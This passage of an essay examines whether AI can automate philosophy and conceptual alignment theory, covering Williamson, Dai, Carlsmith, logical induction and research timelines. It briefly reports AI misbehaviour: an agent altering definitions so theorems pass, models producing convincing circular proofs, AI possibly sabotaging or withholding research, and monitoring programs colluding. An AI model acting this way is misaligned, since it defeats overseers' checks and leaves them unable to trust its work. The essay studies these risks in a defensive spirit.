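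AI has been very good at finding counterexamples in mathematics. No program can confirm a counterexample like Gettier's, because it works only if readers agree that the person in his example lacks knowledge, but readers can judge that within a minute. If AI were close to producing important philosophical results, one would expect a short counterexample to a popular theory to be among the first.

### Williamson's view that philosophy is a science

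How soon AI will produce such results depends partly on what philosophy is. Timothy Williamson, formerly the Wykeham Professor of Logic at Oxford, is a leading defender of anti-exceptionalism about philosophy. The April 2026 essay *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* summarizes his position and explains what it implies for AI.

Williamson thinks philosophy differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from one another. He doesn't claim that it is a natural science, but neither is mathematics. Theoretical physics might be closer to analytic philosophy than to experimental physics. He usually defends his view by arguing that a supposed difference misdescribes philosophy, misdescribes the sciences, or is minor. For example, he rejects the idea that philosophers study words or concepts while scientists study things, because someone who studies knowledge is interested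 in knowledge itself, just as an ornithologist is interested in birds and not in the word "bird".

Two of his claims matter most for automation:

- **Shared methods.** Philosophers reach knowledge in ways that aren't starkly different from those of other researchers. An AI system that can carry out the methods of science should therefore be able to carry out those of philosophy.
- **Small steps.** Philosophy advances through the contributions of thousands of people, some great and some mediocre, and doesn't depend on a series of isolated visionaries. So a large number of AI instances could work on parts of its problems at the same time, as they do in mathematics.

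The argument better supports the claim that AI will eventually automate philosophy than the claim that it will do so soon. If philosophy differs from mathematics as much as biology does, AI could still take much longer to automate philosophy than mathematics. Anti-exceptionalism implies only that AI able to automate the natural and formal sciences in general could also automate philosophy, and AI hasn't yet automated the sciences in general. Even if Williamson is entirely right, success in mathematics could be a poor guide to progress in philosophy, because mathematical proofs are unusually easy to check.

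One commenter on the essay disagrees with its author, arguing that physicists and mathematicians can usually take their basic terms for granted once they have defined them. Philosophers have to keep asking whether their categories are any good, while using categories to do it. The author answers that the other sciences also depend on words and concepts that may mislead them, so the difference looks like one of degree. Turing's definition supports him, since it came from questioning a basic term within mathematical logic. But mathematicians have to do that far less often than philosophers.

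### Dai's answer

Wei Dai, who has written about AI and philosophy since at least 2010, draws the opposite lesson. In a 2023 comment quoted in the essay, he says that we understand how science works much better than how philosophy does, and that the methods people use in the two look different on the surface. He finds it "suspicious" that the same AI methods should happen to work equally well for both. The essay considers Dai more likely to be right than Williamson, but not with confidence.

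The first comment under the essay gives the best answer on Dai's side. It points out that people have formal models of ideal reasoning in mathematics and science, however imperfect, and have nothing remotely comparable for philosophy. For mathematics the model is logic and set theory. For science it is Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that works like this:

1. Consider every computer program that could have produced the observations so far.
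2. Give each program a weight of 2^(−L), where L is its length in bits, so that simpler explanations count for more.
3. Predict the next observation by a weighted vote.

Suppose the observations are 010101, and only two programs fit. One is 10 bits long and repeats "01" forever, so it predicts a 0 next. The other is 20 bits long and prints 010101 followed by only 1s. The shorter program has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight of the longer one, so the method puts the probability of a 0 at about 99.9%. No computer can carry out the method in full, for reasons related to the halting problem. But it defines exactly how far a given set of data should support each theory, and nobody can define in the same way how far an argument should change one's mind about free will.

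According to the comment, understanding a field's methods helps people formalize the field, make faster progress in it, and make AI better at it. If philosophy is just another science, Williamson has to explain why all of this has been so much more successful in mathematics and the natural sciences.

Part of the answer may be that formal understanding came late in those fields too. Euler did mathematics long before anyone had axioms for set theory, and working scientists don't use Solomonoff induction. AI models have also learned to judge proofs written in ordinary prose. But they needed a reliable supply of right and wrong answers, and in philosophy people can agree on all the facts of a case and still disagree about the answer.

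Newcomb's problem, from the same discussion, shows how this happens. A very reliable predictor offers someone two boxes. The open one contains $1,000. The closed one contains $1 million if the predictor expected the person to take only that box, and is empty otherwise. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take only the closed box average $990,000, and people who take both average $11,000.

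One commenter is baffled that anyone could accept such figures and still recommend taking both boxes. Another replies that everyone who recommends it has already taken the figures into account, since they are practically part of the problem. The usual reason for taking both is that the money is already in the closed box or it isn't, so the second box always adds $1,000. Simulating the game a million times would only confirm what both sides already believe about the winnings. They disagree about whether average winnings are the right measure of a rational choice.

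In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), Dai suggests trying to solve what he calls metaphilosophy, which means understanding philosophical reasoning as well as people understand mathematical reasoning. In the discussion under that piece, he says this would allow an AI system to distinguish good arguments from merely persuasive ones. But metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem, and he expects AI to be of little help with it if people haven't made much progress on it by the time AI reaches human level.

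This last step is open to question, because a system can improve at a skill without having a theory of it, as people do when they learn to speak. Another participant guessed in 2019 that AI might even narrow the gap between technology and philosophy, because humans are only "just barely" capable of philosophy and so leave a lot of room for improvement. He called his intuitions fragile and probably wrong. Dai also had a commercial reason for expecting the gap to grow, since companies may invest more in technical ability because customers pay for it.

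### Philosophy as clarifying language

Williamson and Dai both treat philosophy as a search for general answers. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought philosophy should instead clear up confusions that arise from language. If he was right, current models may already be quite good at philosophy, because people use them every day to clarify and criticize writing. Companies also have a strong incentive to make them better at this.

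William James gave an example of such a confusion. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them, and the question is whether the man goes around the squirrel. James answered that he does if "going around" means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it. He doesn't if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it and behind it. Once someone has drawn the distinction, nothing is left to argue about. A current model can draw distinctions like this for almost any muddled question.

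In Meng's study, AI's reported advantage over human experts was twice as large for clarity as for originality, as one would expect on this view. But many philosophical disputes continue after everyone has defined their terms. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the two sides understand each other and still disagree. Dai's worry about persuasive arguments also applies here, because a model's smooth explanation can make a person feel that a confusion has been resolved when it hasn't.

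Williamson rejects the idea that philosophy is mainly about language, so someone who is optimistic about AI has to choose between his grounds for optimism and Wittgenstein's. On Wittgenstein's view, AI is already close to achieving philosophy's goal, but that goal doesn't include new theories. AI could discover new philosophical truths if Williamson is right, but there is much weaker evidence that it is about to do so.

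### Carlsmith on ability and disposition

Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, is interested in one particular job that philosophers do, which is to extend familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases. They typically go back and forth between principles and intuitive judgments:

1. Propose a principle, such as "knowledge is justified true belief".
2. Apply it to an unusual case, such as the stopped clock.
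3. If the result seems wrong, change the principle or give up the intuition. A simple and appealing principle may be worth keeping even if it conflicts with an intuition or two.
4. Repeat until the principles and judgments fit together, a state that philosophers call reflective equilibrium.

Two careful people can follow this procedure and reach different conclusions. Carlsmith's example is whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. There may be no uniquely correct way to extend existing moral practice to this question, but people can still care a great deal about extending it in their own way, even if they can't describe that way. He therefore uses the term "human-like philosophy" for philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection. He allows that some of it may be correct in a stronger sense, and that different humans may endorse different kinds.

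To extend concepts as humans would, an AI system needs both the capability and the disposition to use it instead of reasoning in some other way. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, expects sufficiently advanced AI to have the capability by default, since a system that is better than people at everything will also be better at this. He thinks such a system will know how humans would extend a concept, and that the main challenge is getting it to extend the concept that way when it acts.

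The distinction makes the claim that AI can do philosophy more complicated than the claim that it can prove theorems. A proof's validity doesn't depend on what led the system to write it. But when a moral question has no objectively correct answer, a brilliant argument may start from priorities that readers would reject if they noticed them. Blind ratings of short texts can't reveal these priorities, especially when a system reasons about cases that the raters can't follow.

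Carlsmith also thinks philosophy may be harder to evaluate than the rest of conceptual research. People training AI to forecast the distant future can at least test it on older forecasts whose outcomes are now known. Philosophy, especially ethics, provides no such feedback. Observing that philosophers have come to agree on something doesn't establish that they are right.

He still sees plenty to try. Developers could collect excellent examples of philosophical reasoning, preferably from people who had to apply a principle to a new real-life situation, because academic papers mostly contain more theoretical arguments. They could draw on related skills, such as the rigor of logic, the calibration of good forecasters and the sensitivity to language found in literature. They could also let models reflect on their own principles in a contained setting and study the conclusions they reach. None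 of this requires solving metaphilosophy first, though Dai would probably ask how anyone will recognize the good examples.

### Disagreement that doesn't end

Daniel Kaufman, a retired philosopher, thinks enthusiasts have misunderstood philosophy. In his post on Leiter Reports, he objects to the idea that philosophers are trying to accumulate a "pile of truths", so that it doesn't matter who or what finds them. He says that people have credibly disagreed about every significant philosophical question for millennia, and that theories return even after supposed refutations. He considers philosophy much more like literature than science, an expression of a particular person's outlook and voice.

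If Kaufman is right, training has nothing to converge on. He doesn't make this point, but a mathematician who works in AI comes close to it in the comments, pointing out that a computer can't grade philosophy the way it grades programs and proofs. Using a second model as the judge reportedly helps only a little, because models are about as good at evaluating informal writing as at producing it. The mathematician adds that AI has gone so far beyond his early expectations that he is now reluctant to say what it will never do.

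Wallace thinks philosophy's record of endless disagreement is partly a selection effect. Whether matter consists of atoms and whether the universe had a beginning were once philosophical questions. They moved into the sciences when people found ways to make lasting progress on them, which left philosophy with the questions nobody knew how to settle. If AI settled another question, it might leave philosophy in the same way, and philosophy would still look like a field where nothing is resolved. A skeptic who predicts that AI will never solve a philosophical problem could then be right only because people stop calling problems philosophical once they are solved.

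Wallace also suggests that the rejection of slavery is an irreversible moral advance. Kaufman doubts that philosophers deserve the credit, and warns that such a consensus can reverse. He does not answer the examples from science.

Another reply is that although philosophers will never agree on the big questions, they can still discover smaller truths, such as that one view has an unexpected consequence or that two views are incompatible. A. B. Jimenez-Cordero likewise thinks philosophers accumulate knowledge of the "argumentative landscape", including which version of a theory fails against which objection. Much of this work consists of trying combinations. If a theory has eight versions and faces 30 known objections, there are 240 pairs to examine. A philosopher might cover a few of them in a paper, while an AI system could go through all 240 in an afternoon. Jimenez-Cordero expects AI to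 be excellent at this, and perhaps superhuman.

Some of these smaller questions are also easier to check. Consider an old argument about free will:

1. If determinism is true, the distant past and the laws of nature together fix everything I do.
2. I have no choice about the distant past or the laws of nature.
3. If I have no choice about certain facts, and they fix what I do, then I have no choice about what I do.
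4. So if determinism is true, I have no choice about what I do.

Lean could confirm that step 4 follows from the other three, but not that those three are true. Philosophers who think free will is compatible with determinism usually reject step 3 or question what "choice" means in it. Showing that everyone must either accept the conclusion or reject a premise is still a result, and AI is good at producing results of this kind.

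Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros are building a system around this idea. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay 2026) describes a working prototype, Pensatura, which so far covers philosophical questions about AI research. It records each argument's premises and a separate claim about how they support the conclusion, so that people can object to that claim as well as to the premises. Later inquiries can reuse or challenge what earlier ones recorded. The system checks formalized arguments with Lean and has tools for assessing probabilities. A growing record like this could make AI very useful for mapping positions, even if AI never produced a premise that persuaded people who disagree.

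Mapping positions leaves out where the questions come from. In *filosoofia automatiseerimisest*, the philosopher Oliver Laas discusses a recent book by Louis Vervoort. Vervoort wants AI to work on relatively contained problems, such as causation and free will, by surveying the existing solutions and then looking for a consistent theory that solves as many connected problems as possible. He says that models already do the survey very well, and he expects them to do more and more of the theory-building. Laas replies that raising problems has been just as important in philosophy as solving them. Socrates, for example, bothered people in the marketplace to make them doubt what they thought they knew.

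Laas sees no reason why models couldn't do this too, within the limits of their training data. He considers it an open question whether they could start something that can't be derived from the data, such as a new school or tradition. Models can generate any number of questions, but he thinks people decide which ones are philosophical, sometimes because of the kind of beings people are. For example, the meaning of life troubles us partly because we have bodies and will die.

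### Whether philosophy should be automated

Some philosophers would object to automation even if AI did the work well. Mitchell-Yellin, for example, argues in the discussion under Kaufman's post that even if philosophy aims at truths, the value of understanding something through one's own effort may outweigh any gain in efficiency. He later distinguishes a work's value for its author from its value for readers. An author may have good reason to avoid AI while a reader of the same paper doesn't care how it was produced, and the two needn't disagree.

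Laas thinks readers should sometimes care whether a person or an AI wrote a philosophical claim. If ChatGPT produces the sentence "pleasure is the meaning of life", it is following patterns in its training data. When Epicurus wrote the same thing, he was drawing on a life somewhat like the reader's, which gives the reader more hope that the advice will work. This is a good reason to prefer Epicurus on how to live, but it matters much less for a question like whether the argument about determinism is valid.

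Goldstein takes the opposite view. Kaufman quotes him as saying that researchers have a duty to use "all of the resources available" to produce the best work they can. Strohmaier also welcomes automation. He expects AI systems to drive a significant part of philosophical research, which would make philosophy capital-intensive, with results depending more on money for computing than they do today.

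Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* reports that *Philosophy & Public Affairs* has decided against repeating its experiment and now bans AI-authored work. Lazar, an associate editor of the journal, says his own new conference and book series treats philosophical progress as more than the accumulation of true claims. If that is right, people would still have philosophy to do even if a machine produced true claims faster than any philosopher, because they would have to understand the claims and work out what to make of them.

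## What follows for human work on the theory of AI alignment

Even someone who is certain that AI will soon do conceptual work must decide what to do until then. The argument's last step is that the conceptual work people do now has little lasting value. For the theory of AI alignment, the best case for this step is an arithmetical argument.

### How fast AI could repeat the work

Suppose 50 people work on alignment theory for two years, a total of 100 person-years, and AI then becomes able to do the work of 10,000 such researchers. The AI could do another 100 person-years of work in a hundredth of a year, or about 3.7 days. If only the amount of labor matters, the 50 people have put the field ahead by only that much time.

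The result depends on how much of the AI labor goes to alignment. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* puts safety teams at less than 5% of staff at each of five large AI companies. If a company gave alignment 3% of its 10,000 artificial researchers, 100 person-years of work would take them four months. That is still quick, but it could be a long time if AI were also speeding up the development of more dangerous systems.

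Early work can also be worth more than the labor that goes into it. The simplest case is when someone needs the result before AI can do the work. If a company has to decide in 2027 whether a system is safe to release, an answer that AI could easily produce in 2028 would come too late.

Some work can't be sped up by adding researchers. If people have to use a new definition for six months before its faults show, and reaching a good definition takes four rounds of this, the process takes two years whether there are 50 researchers or 10,000. AI could shorten the rounds by doing some of the testing itself, but not if the test is whether people come to agree or how the next generation of models behaves.

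Early human work can also direct what artificial researchers do later. In one year, 10,000 artificial researchers supply 10,000 person-years. If the 50 people's work shifts 1% of that time from a useless question to a useful one, it gains 100 person-years, as much as they put in. AI's record in mathematics suggests that direction matters. Mowshowitz notes that after OpenAI's unreleased model constructed its non-sofic group, two public models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, did the same in their ordinary chat interfaces. They could apparently have done it earlier if someone had asked.

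Finally, people may need to understand the concepts of alignment theory to judge what AI produces. If they start learning the subject only after an AI has made a proposal, they could take years to understand something the AI wrote in four days.

These arguments do not justify all early work. Proving a lemma now saves only a few days if nobody needs it yet and AI will be able to prove it in an afternoon. Whether starting a whole research program early would save more time depends on what the program consists of.

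### Logical induction

Agent foundations has one well-known success that shows the different kinds of work involved. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a theory of how to be uncertain about mathematical facts. It begins with someone who doesn't know whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even. Unlike someone who doesn't know how a coin landed, this person could find out just by thinking for longer.

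Ordinary probability theory cannot represent this kind of uncertainty. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit is a 7. In logic, any statement implies a true one, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7. Anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must then be equally certain about the digit without having calculated it, and by the same argument a perfect probabilistic reasoner would already know every mathematical truth.

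The puzzle matters for alignment because an AI system that reasons about itself or other programs will often have to act before it can prove anything. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the example of a program that must estimate whether another program will cooperate with it.

For a long time it wasn't clear what would count as a solution. Since at least 1950, people had instead listed properties that good reasoning ought to have. For example, a reasoner should give a probability of about 10% to the claim that some very distant digit of π is a 7, and should never be certain of a mathematical claim without a proof. Garrabrant and colleagues found a single criterion from which many of these properties follow. It treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market:

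1. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the statement on a given day is the price at which anyone can buy or sell the share.
2. A separate, slow process proves theorems one after another, which gradually settles what the shares are worth.
3. A trader is a strategy for buying and selling that a computer can work out efficiently. "Efficiently" means in polynomial time, so that the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.
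4. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount.
5. The reasoner meets the criterion if no efficient trader exploits the market.

Suppose the price of "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" is 50 cents for every *n*. A trader can sell one share, wait until the digit is known, then sell the next. It gains 50 cents about nine times in ten and loses 50 cents about one time in ten, for an average gain of 40 cents a share. After 1,000 digits it is about $400 ahead, and its winnings keep growing, so these prices fail the criterion. At 10 cents a share, the trader would only break even.

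The criterion also limits inconsistency. If two statements can't both be true but are priced at 60 and 70 cents, a trader can sell one share of each for $1.30 and never have to pay out more than $1. The criterion allows a single mistake like this, but not an endless supply of them, which would let some trader grow rich without risk.

The main theorem, as stated in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), is that such a reasoner exists. For any process that proves theorems, there is a computable sequence of prices that meets the criterion. The proof constructs one by combining all the possible traders into a single trader, with a limit on how much each can lose, and then setting each day's prices so that the combined trader can gain almost nothing whatever turns out to be true. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, provided that traders change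 their orders gradually as prices change.

Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes computing power, it doesn't select which questions to work on, and its guarantees hold only in the long run.

### Which parts AI could do now

Once someone has written down the criterion, proving the existence theorem and working out which desirable properties follow are both posed problems. AI systems have recently settled far harder posed problems, so they could probably have proved most of the paper's theorems from its definitions. Nobody can test this cleanly with current models because they were almost certainly trained on the paper. Models could also have collected the desirable properties from the literature and checked them for conflicts.

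Proposing the criterion, which was built from old ideas, is harder to assess. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had defended ordinary probability theory by showing that anyone who breaks its rules will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money. Garrabrant and colleagues kept this idea but considered only traders who can compute their bets efficiently. This looks a lot like the recombination found in the best AI proofs.

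The list of properties also provided a partial check that Turing didn't have. A system could propose 1,000 criteria and, for each one, try to prove that some algorithm meets it, then count how many of the properties follow. Logical induction is therefore a fairly favorable case for AI. But the check existed only because people had spent more than sixty years saying what good reasoning under this kind of uncertainty should look like. Passing it also doesn't show that a theory will help align an AI system.

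### A problem with no criterion to hand over

Agent foundations also needs an account of what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true, a supposition researchers call a counterlogical. For example, if 7 were even, 8 would be odd if we kept the rule that odd and even numbers alternate, but it would still be even if we kept the fact that 8 is twice 4. Ordinary logic doesn't help us choose between these answers, because in it a false statement implies everything.

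Suppose a program has to choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The program is a fixed calculation, so which bill it takes is a mathematical fact. If it takes the $5, then "it takes the $10" is false. In ordinary logic, an "if" statement with a false condition is always true, so "if it takes the $10, it ends up with nothing" is true. A program that relied on statements like this might take the $5 because of them. To choose sensibly, it has to work out what would really happen if it took the $10, even when it is mathematically false that it does.

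Logical induction helps somewhat while the answer is still unknown, because a reasoner can use it to estimate how probable one statement is if another is true. But once the slow deductive process refutes a statement, that statement's probability goes to zero, and the method no longer gives useful estimates of what would follow from it.

A commenter in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* (2026), an online discussion about recruiting mathematicians to alignment, says this work is so hard to delegate because counterlogicals concern things that don't exist, so even listing the properties they should have requires philosophical progress. A working mathematician who sometimes thinks about these problems agrees that many of them are either ill-defined or too hard.

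AI could still do a lot of the work on a theory of alignment. It could suggest properties for the theory to have, and prove that no theory can have all of them at once. A proof that five plausible properties are incompatible would be a real result, but someone would still have to decide which to give up, because the proof can't determine that.

This may be normal in the field. Manifund's *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean*, a funding proposal from a trained mathematician, concedes that theoretical AI safety is short of good definitions and conjectures rather than proofs. For example, there isn't yet a good mathematical definition of a safe AI system.

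### What AI has contributed so far

AI has done more where people had already supplied the definitions. One such area is open-source game theory, which studies programs that can read each other's code before they act. The usual example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

Consider a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove from the standard axioms of arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots seem to be stuck, since each is waiting for a proof about the other. In fact they cooperate:

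1. Let φ be the statement "both FairBots cooperate".
2. If φ has a proof, each FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes φ true. The axioms are strong enough to prove this: "if φ has a proof, then φ".
3. According to a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, whenever the axioms prove "if φ has a proof, then φ", they also prove φ itself.
4. So φ has a proof. Both programs find it and cooperate.

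This version of FairBot may search forever for a proof. In 2019 Andrew Critch published a version of Löb's theorem for programs that consider only proofs up to a certain length. According to Levine, GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in Critch's proof in 2026 and proposed a repair, and Critch then corrected one of the theorem's assumptions. AI has thus already improved one piece of alignment theory, by finding a gap that people had overlooked for seven years.

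In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) used generative AI tools in their work and checked their theorems in Lean. They proved how two programs, DupocBot and CupodBot, play against each other, answering a question that was already precise when Critch and others left it open in 2022.

In a more conceptual part of their paper, Duclaux and colleagues give each program a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. They do this because real AI systems rarely see each other's full code, and may have no information about each other except that they come from the same company or model family. In their experiments, programs with more information about each other cooperated more. If developers have set the programs to watch one another for misbehavior, this cooperation is collusion, so it could be safer to limit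 that information. Lean can check the theorems, but someone still has to judge whether the Prisoner's Dilemma is a good model of how AI systems would collude.

### An overnight supply of open problems

Sol found the gap while checking other AI work. Overnight in July 2026, while Levine slept, Claude Fable wrote about 200 pages of open problems in the mathematics of AI safety. Levine asked Sol to check whether each problem was really open, precisely stated and plausibly relevant. Those that passed became the start of a public repository, Math for AI Safety. When he announced it, Levine described the AI-generated material as more than 100 pages of problems in eight research agendas.

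One problem in Levine's survey comes from an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to move right instead of to reach the coin. The problem uses a one-dimensional version of the game, in which the coin appears at a random place in some fraction of the training games and at the right end in the rest. The task is to determine how likely the trained network is to move right when the coin is somewhere else. Levine says the answer is unknown for networks of finite size, even in very small cases.

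That is a good problem to pose because it is precise, it has easy first cases to try, and an answer could help predict when training will produce the wrong goal. But it is a more exact version of a known concern. People had already noticed that a system can stay competent while pursuing an unintended goal, and had named this "goal misgeneralization".

Levine reports no expert ratings of the problems. An AI system judged their relevance, and the mathematicians who commented on a draft of the survey didn't score the whole collection. A related project, the AI Safety Formalization Atlas, collects verdicts on proposed solutions, which will show which problems people and machines can solve but won't measure whether those problems were worth solving. A useful test would mix the AI-generated problems with problems written by alignment researchers and ask experts, without telling them which are which,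 how much a solution to each would change their own work.

### When a proof only looks right

The main worry about using AI for this kind of theory is that its output will be convincing but wrong. In *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, written in early 2025, Abram Demski, who works on agent foundations, says that when he gave a model a technical problem, he got back a plausible answer that turned out to assume what it was supposed to prove. Claude 3.5 was the first model whose proofs fooled him for a while. OpenAI's o1 seemed better mainly in that its errors took him longer to find.

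This description of what AI can do in mathematics is out of date. Demski said at the time that he could ask a model for a machine-checkable proof and count it as a failure if the model couldn't give one. Models now produce such proofs for famous conjectures, and Lean rejects circular arguments. Models have improved less at helping people understand mathematics. In *LLMs in math 2026*, Pixton (2026) says that 2026 was probably the year when some conversations with language models became a net benefit to his understanding of mathematics, though the effect was still fairly small.

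Errors can also be in the definitions rather than the proofs. The mathematician behind the Manifund proposal has seen Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, occasionally change a definition to make a theorem easier to prove, and Lean would accept the result. To prevent this, the mathematician proposes that a person write the definitions and theorem statements, along with small test results that should hold if the definitions are right, and leave most of the proofs to AI. This is practical because the statements are usually much shorter than the proofs. It works less well when nobody knows what the definition should be.

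Demski's larger fear, which he takes from the researcher John Wentworth, is that a company will ask AI how to align a superintelligence, receive a plausible but wrong answer, and act on it. One commenter objected that an AI this unreliable would also be bad at making AI more powerful, so the company wouldn't get far enough to be in danger. Demski replied that developers can quickly test whether a change makes a system more capable in the short term, but they discover mistakes about its long-term effects much later. This is the same asymmetry between checkable and uncheckable work, with higher stakes, and it is a reason to develop ways of spotting bad answers before anyone has to rely on AI's answers.

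Demski hopes that logical induction could help make models more truthful, because it comes with guarantees about how it reasons. He also thinks it is a plausible formal sketch of metaphilosophy, the theory of philosophical reasoning that Dai wants. If he is right, a human concept from 2016 would help direct AI labor more than a decade later. But he calls these ideas conjectural, and turning an impractical algorithm into a better language model would be a large step.

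### Carlsmith's plan

Carlsmith wants to first automate the alignment research that people can check by experiment or formal proof, and then use it to help with the conceptual research. His first milestone is AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that building such AI can't be harder than aligning a superintelligence, so people who could align a superintelligence unaided could also build these AI researchers. They would then have much more labor for the remaining alignment work.

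Automated researchers would help with conceptual alignment work largely by developing better ways to evaluate AI. They could run huge numbers of experiments on how training generalizes, how to read a model's internal workings, and how to catch a model that is deliberately deceiving people. For example, they might plant errors in alignment arguments and measure how often a person assisted by AI finds them. A method of assistance that did well could then help people assess new conceptual work, though new arguments may have flaws that nobody would have thought to plant.

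Carlsmith points out that people judge research partly by where it came from. Someone who can't follow a string theory textbook can still trust it because of the professors who wrote it and the experts who reviewed it. People usually know that a human colleague is trying to do good work. They have less evidence that an AI system is, since it may have learned to please the reader, so they may need to understand its arguments better than they would a colleague's.

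Carlsmith lists many ways the plan could fail. The AI could sabotage its research or hold back its best ideas. Companies might not invest enough computing power or staff, or AIs capable of doing the research might arrive too late to do enough of it. He has no clever answer to these practical problems, and thinks they make it important to be able to slow AI development.

Automation could also fail for lack of data, because alignment is a young field with few examples of good work and few experts to give feedback. This is a reason to do conceptual work now, since it produces examples and the people who do it become the experts. The benefit is smaller than it would be in mathematics, because alignment researchers disagree about which existing work is good. A collection of disputed ideas might still be useful if it recorded the objections to each one.

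Carlsmith's plan makes some theoretical work less urgent, particularly long proofs from settled definitions, but it doesn't require theorists to stop working and wait for AI. Hilton, who works on alignment theory, said in 2025 that AI was already helping with it. Hilton expects the mathematical side to speed up considerably but thinks the field may still run into philosophical obstacles. If both happen, there will be more proofs and a greater need for people who can judge which ones matter.

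### Whether anyone can point to the right problems

Benson-Tilsen, who co-developed logical induction, is much more pessimistic. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, he says he doesn't think it is feasible to direct people to the parts of the problem that matter. In his experience, few people will spend years on a hard, unresolved question while staying willing to revise their basic assumptions. He estimates that three times the alignment research done in the past two decades still wouldn't come close to solving the problem. He calls this a very rough judgment and says he may be deluded.

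If Benson-Tilsen is right, the labor illustration is misleading about both the human and the artificial researchers. The 50 people's two years of work may be of little use even if AI never repeats it, because they were probably working on the wrong things. The 10,000 artificial researchers may not help either, since whoever instructs them would have to know what to ask for. Benson-Tilsen would rather see mathematicians and scientists work on increasing human intelligence.

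The history of the field partly supports him. About a decade ago, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tried to turn parts of alignment into attractive mathematical problems. In the same discussion, someone who had followed those efforts asked whether the strategy had ever produced useful work or drawn people into the wider subject. Logical induction shows that researchers can turn a vague puzzle into a theorem, but not that the theorem brought safe AI much closer.

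Still, his argument is hard to act on. If nobody can identify the important problems, it is also hard to know that people aren't working on them. And some of the obstacles he describes, such as losing patience with a question after a few months, might not apply to an AI system that can work on the question indefinitely, if people can find a way to reward it.

### What the timelines imply

The value of working now also depends on how soon AI could take over the work. Some forecasts give very early dates. Arb Research lists the dates by which AI companies' leaders say they will have fully automated AI research and development, including one of mid-2027. Patel forecasts expert-level AI in every field in 2030, possibly in 2027.

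As a rough comparison, Levine reports that AI's time horizon on software tasks, the length of task it completes half the time, had reached about sixteen hours by May 2026. It had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster recently. The six months of work that Litt thought might be enough for high-quality mathematical research is roughly 1,000 working hours, or six doublings from sixteen hours. The time horizon would reach that length in November 2029 if it doubled every seven months, and in May 2028 if it doubled every four. But this trend is for software tasks, and a 50% success rate may be too low for research where nobody can easily tell which attempts succeeded.

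Others expect a longer wait. Benson-Tilsen rejects confident forecasts that human-level AI is less than ten years away. In a 2025 forecast that excluded any speed-up from AI doing AI research, Hilton doubted that AI would automate more than a few percent of the economy by 2033.

If AI can do all conceptual work by 2028, a project that needs five years to produce results isn't worth starting for those results. People could still write down what would count as a failure of a proposed alignment method, collect arguments whose flaws experts already understand, and learn the existing theory well enough to question an AI about it. All of this can be useful within a year or two, even if it doesn't lead to a great discovery.

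If AI can't automate conceptual work until the late 2030s, ordinary long-term research makes sense. Researchers have time to use a new definition and correct it several times, and students have time to become experts. Waiting for AI would mean giving up a decade of progress in the hope of making it up quickly once AI can do the work.

Hilton describes a period in which proofs are very easy to obtain but AI has not generally replaced researchers. Such a period would change human work on alignment theory more than it would reduce the need for it. Someone who can turn a philosophical question about AI into a precise statement could have a proof or a counterexample the same day. One reader of Hilton's forecast wrote that it would be one of the saddest ways to fail if AI could have solved alignment within two or three years, but too few theorists were working on how to ask it.

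Researchers can plan without settling on a single date for when AI will be able to repeat their work. Suppose a researcher thinks 2028 and 2036 are equally likely. A project that finishes in 2028 would be zero or eight years ahead of AI, an average of four. One that finishes in 2032 would be either too late or four years ahead, an average of two. Other things being equal, projects that produce something usable early are better under this uncertainty. A long project can do this too, if its first year produces a clearer question that people or machines can already work on.
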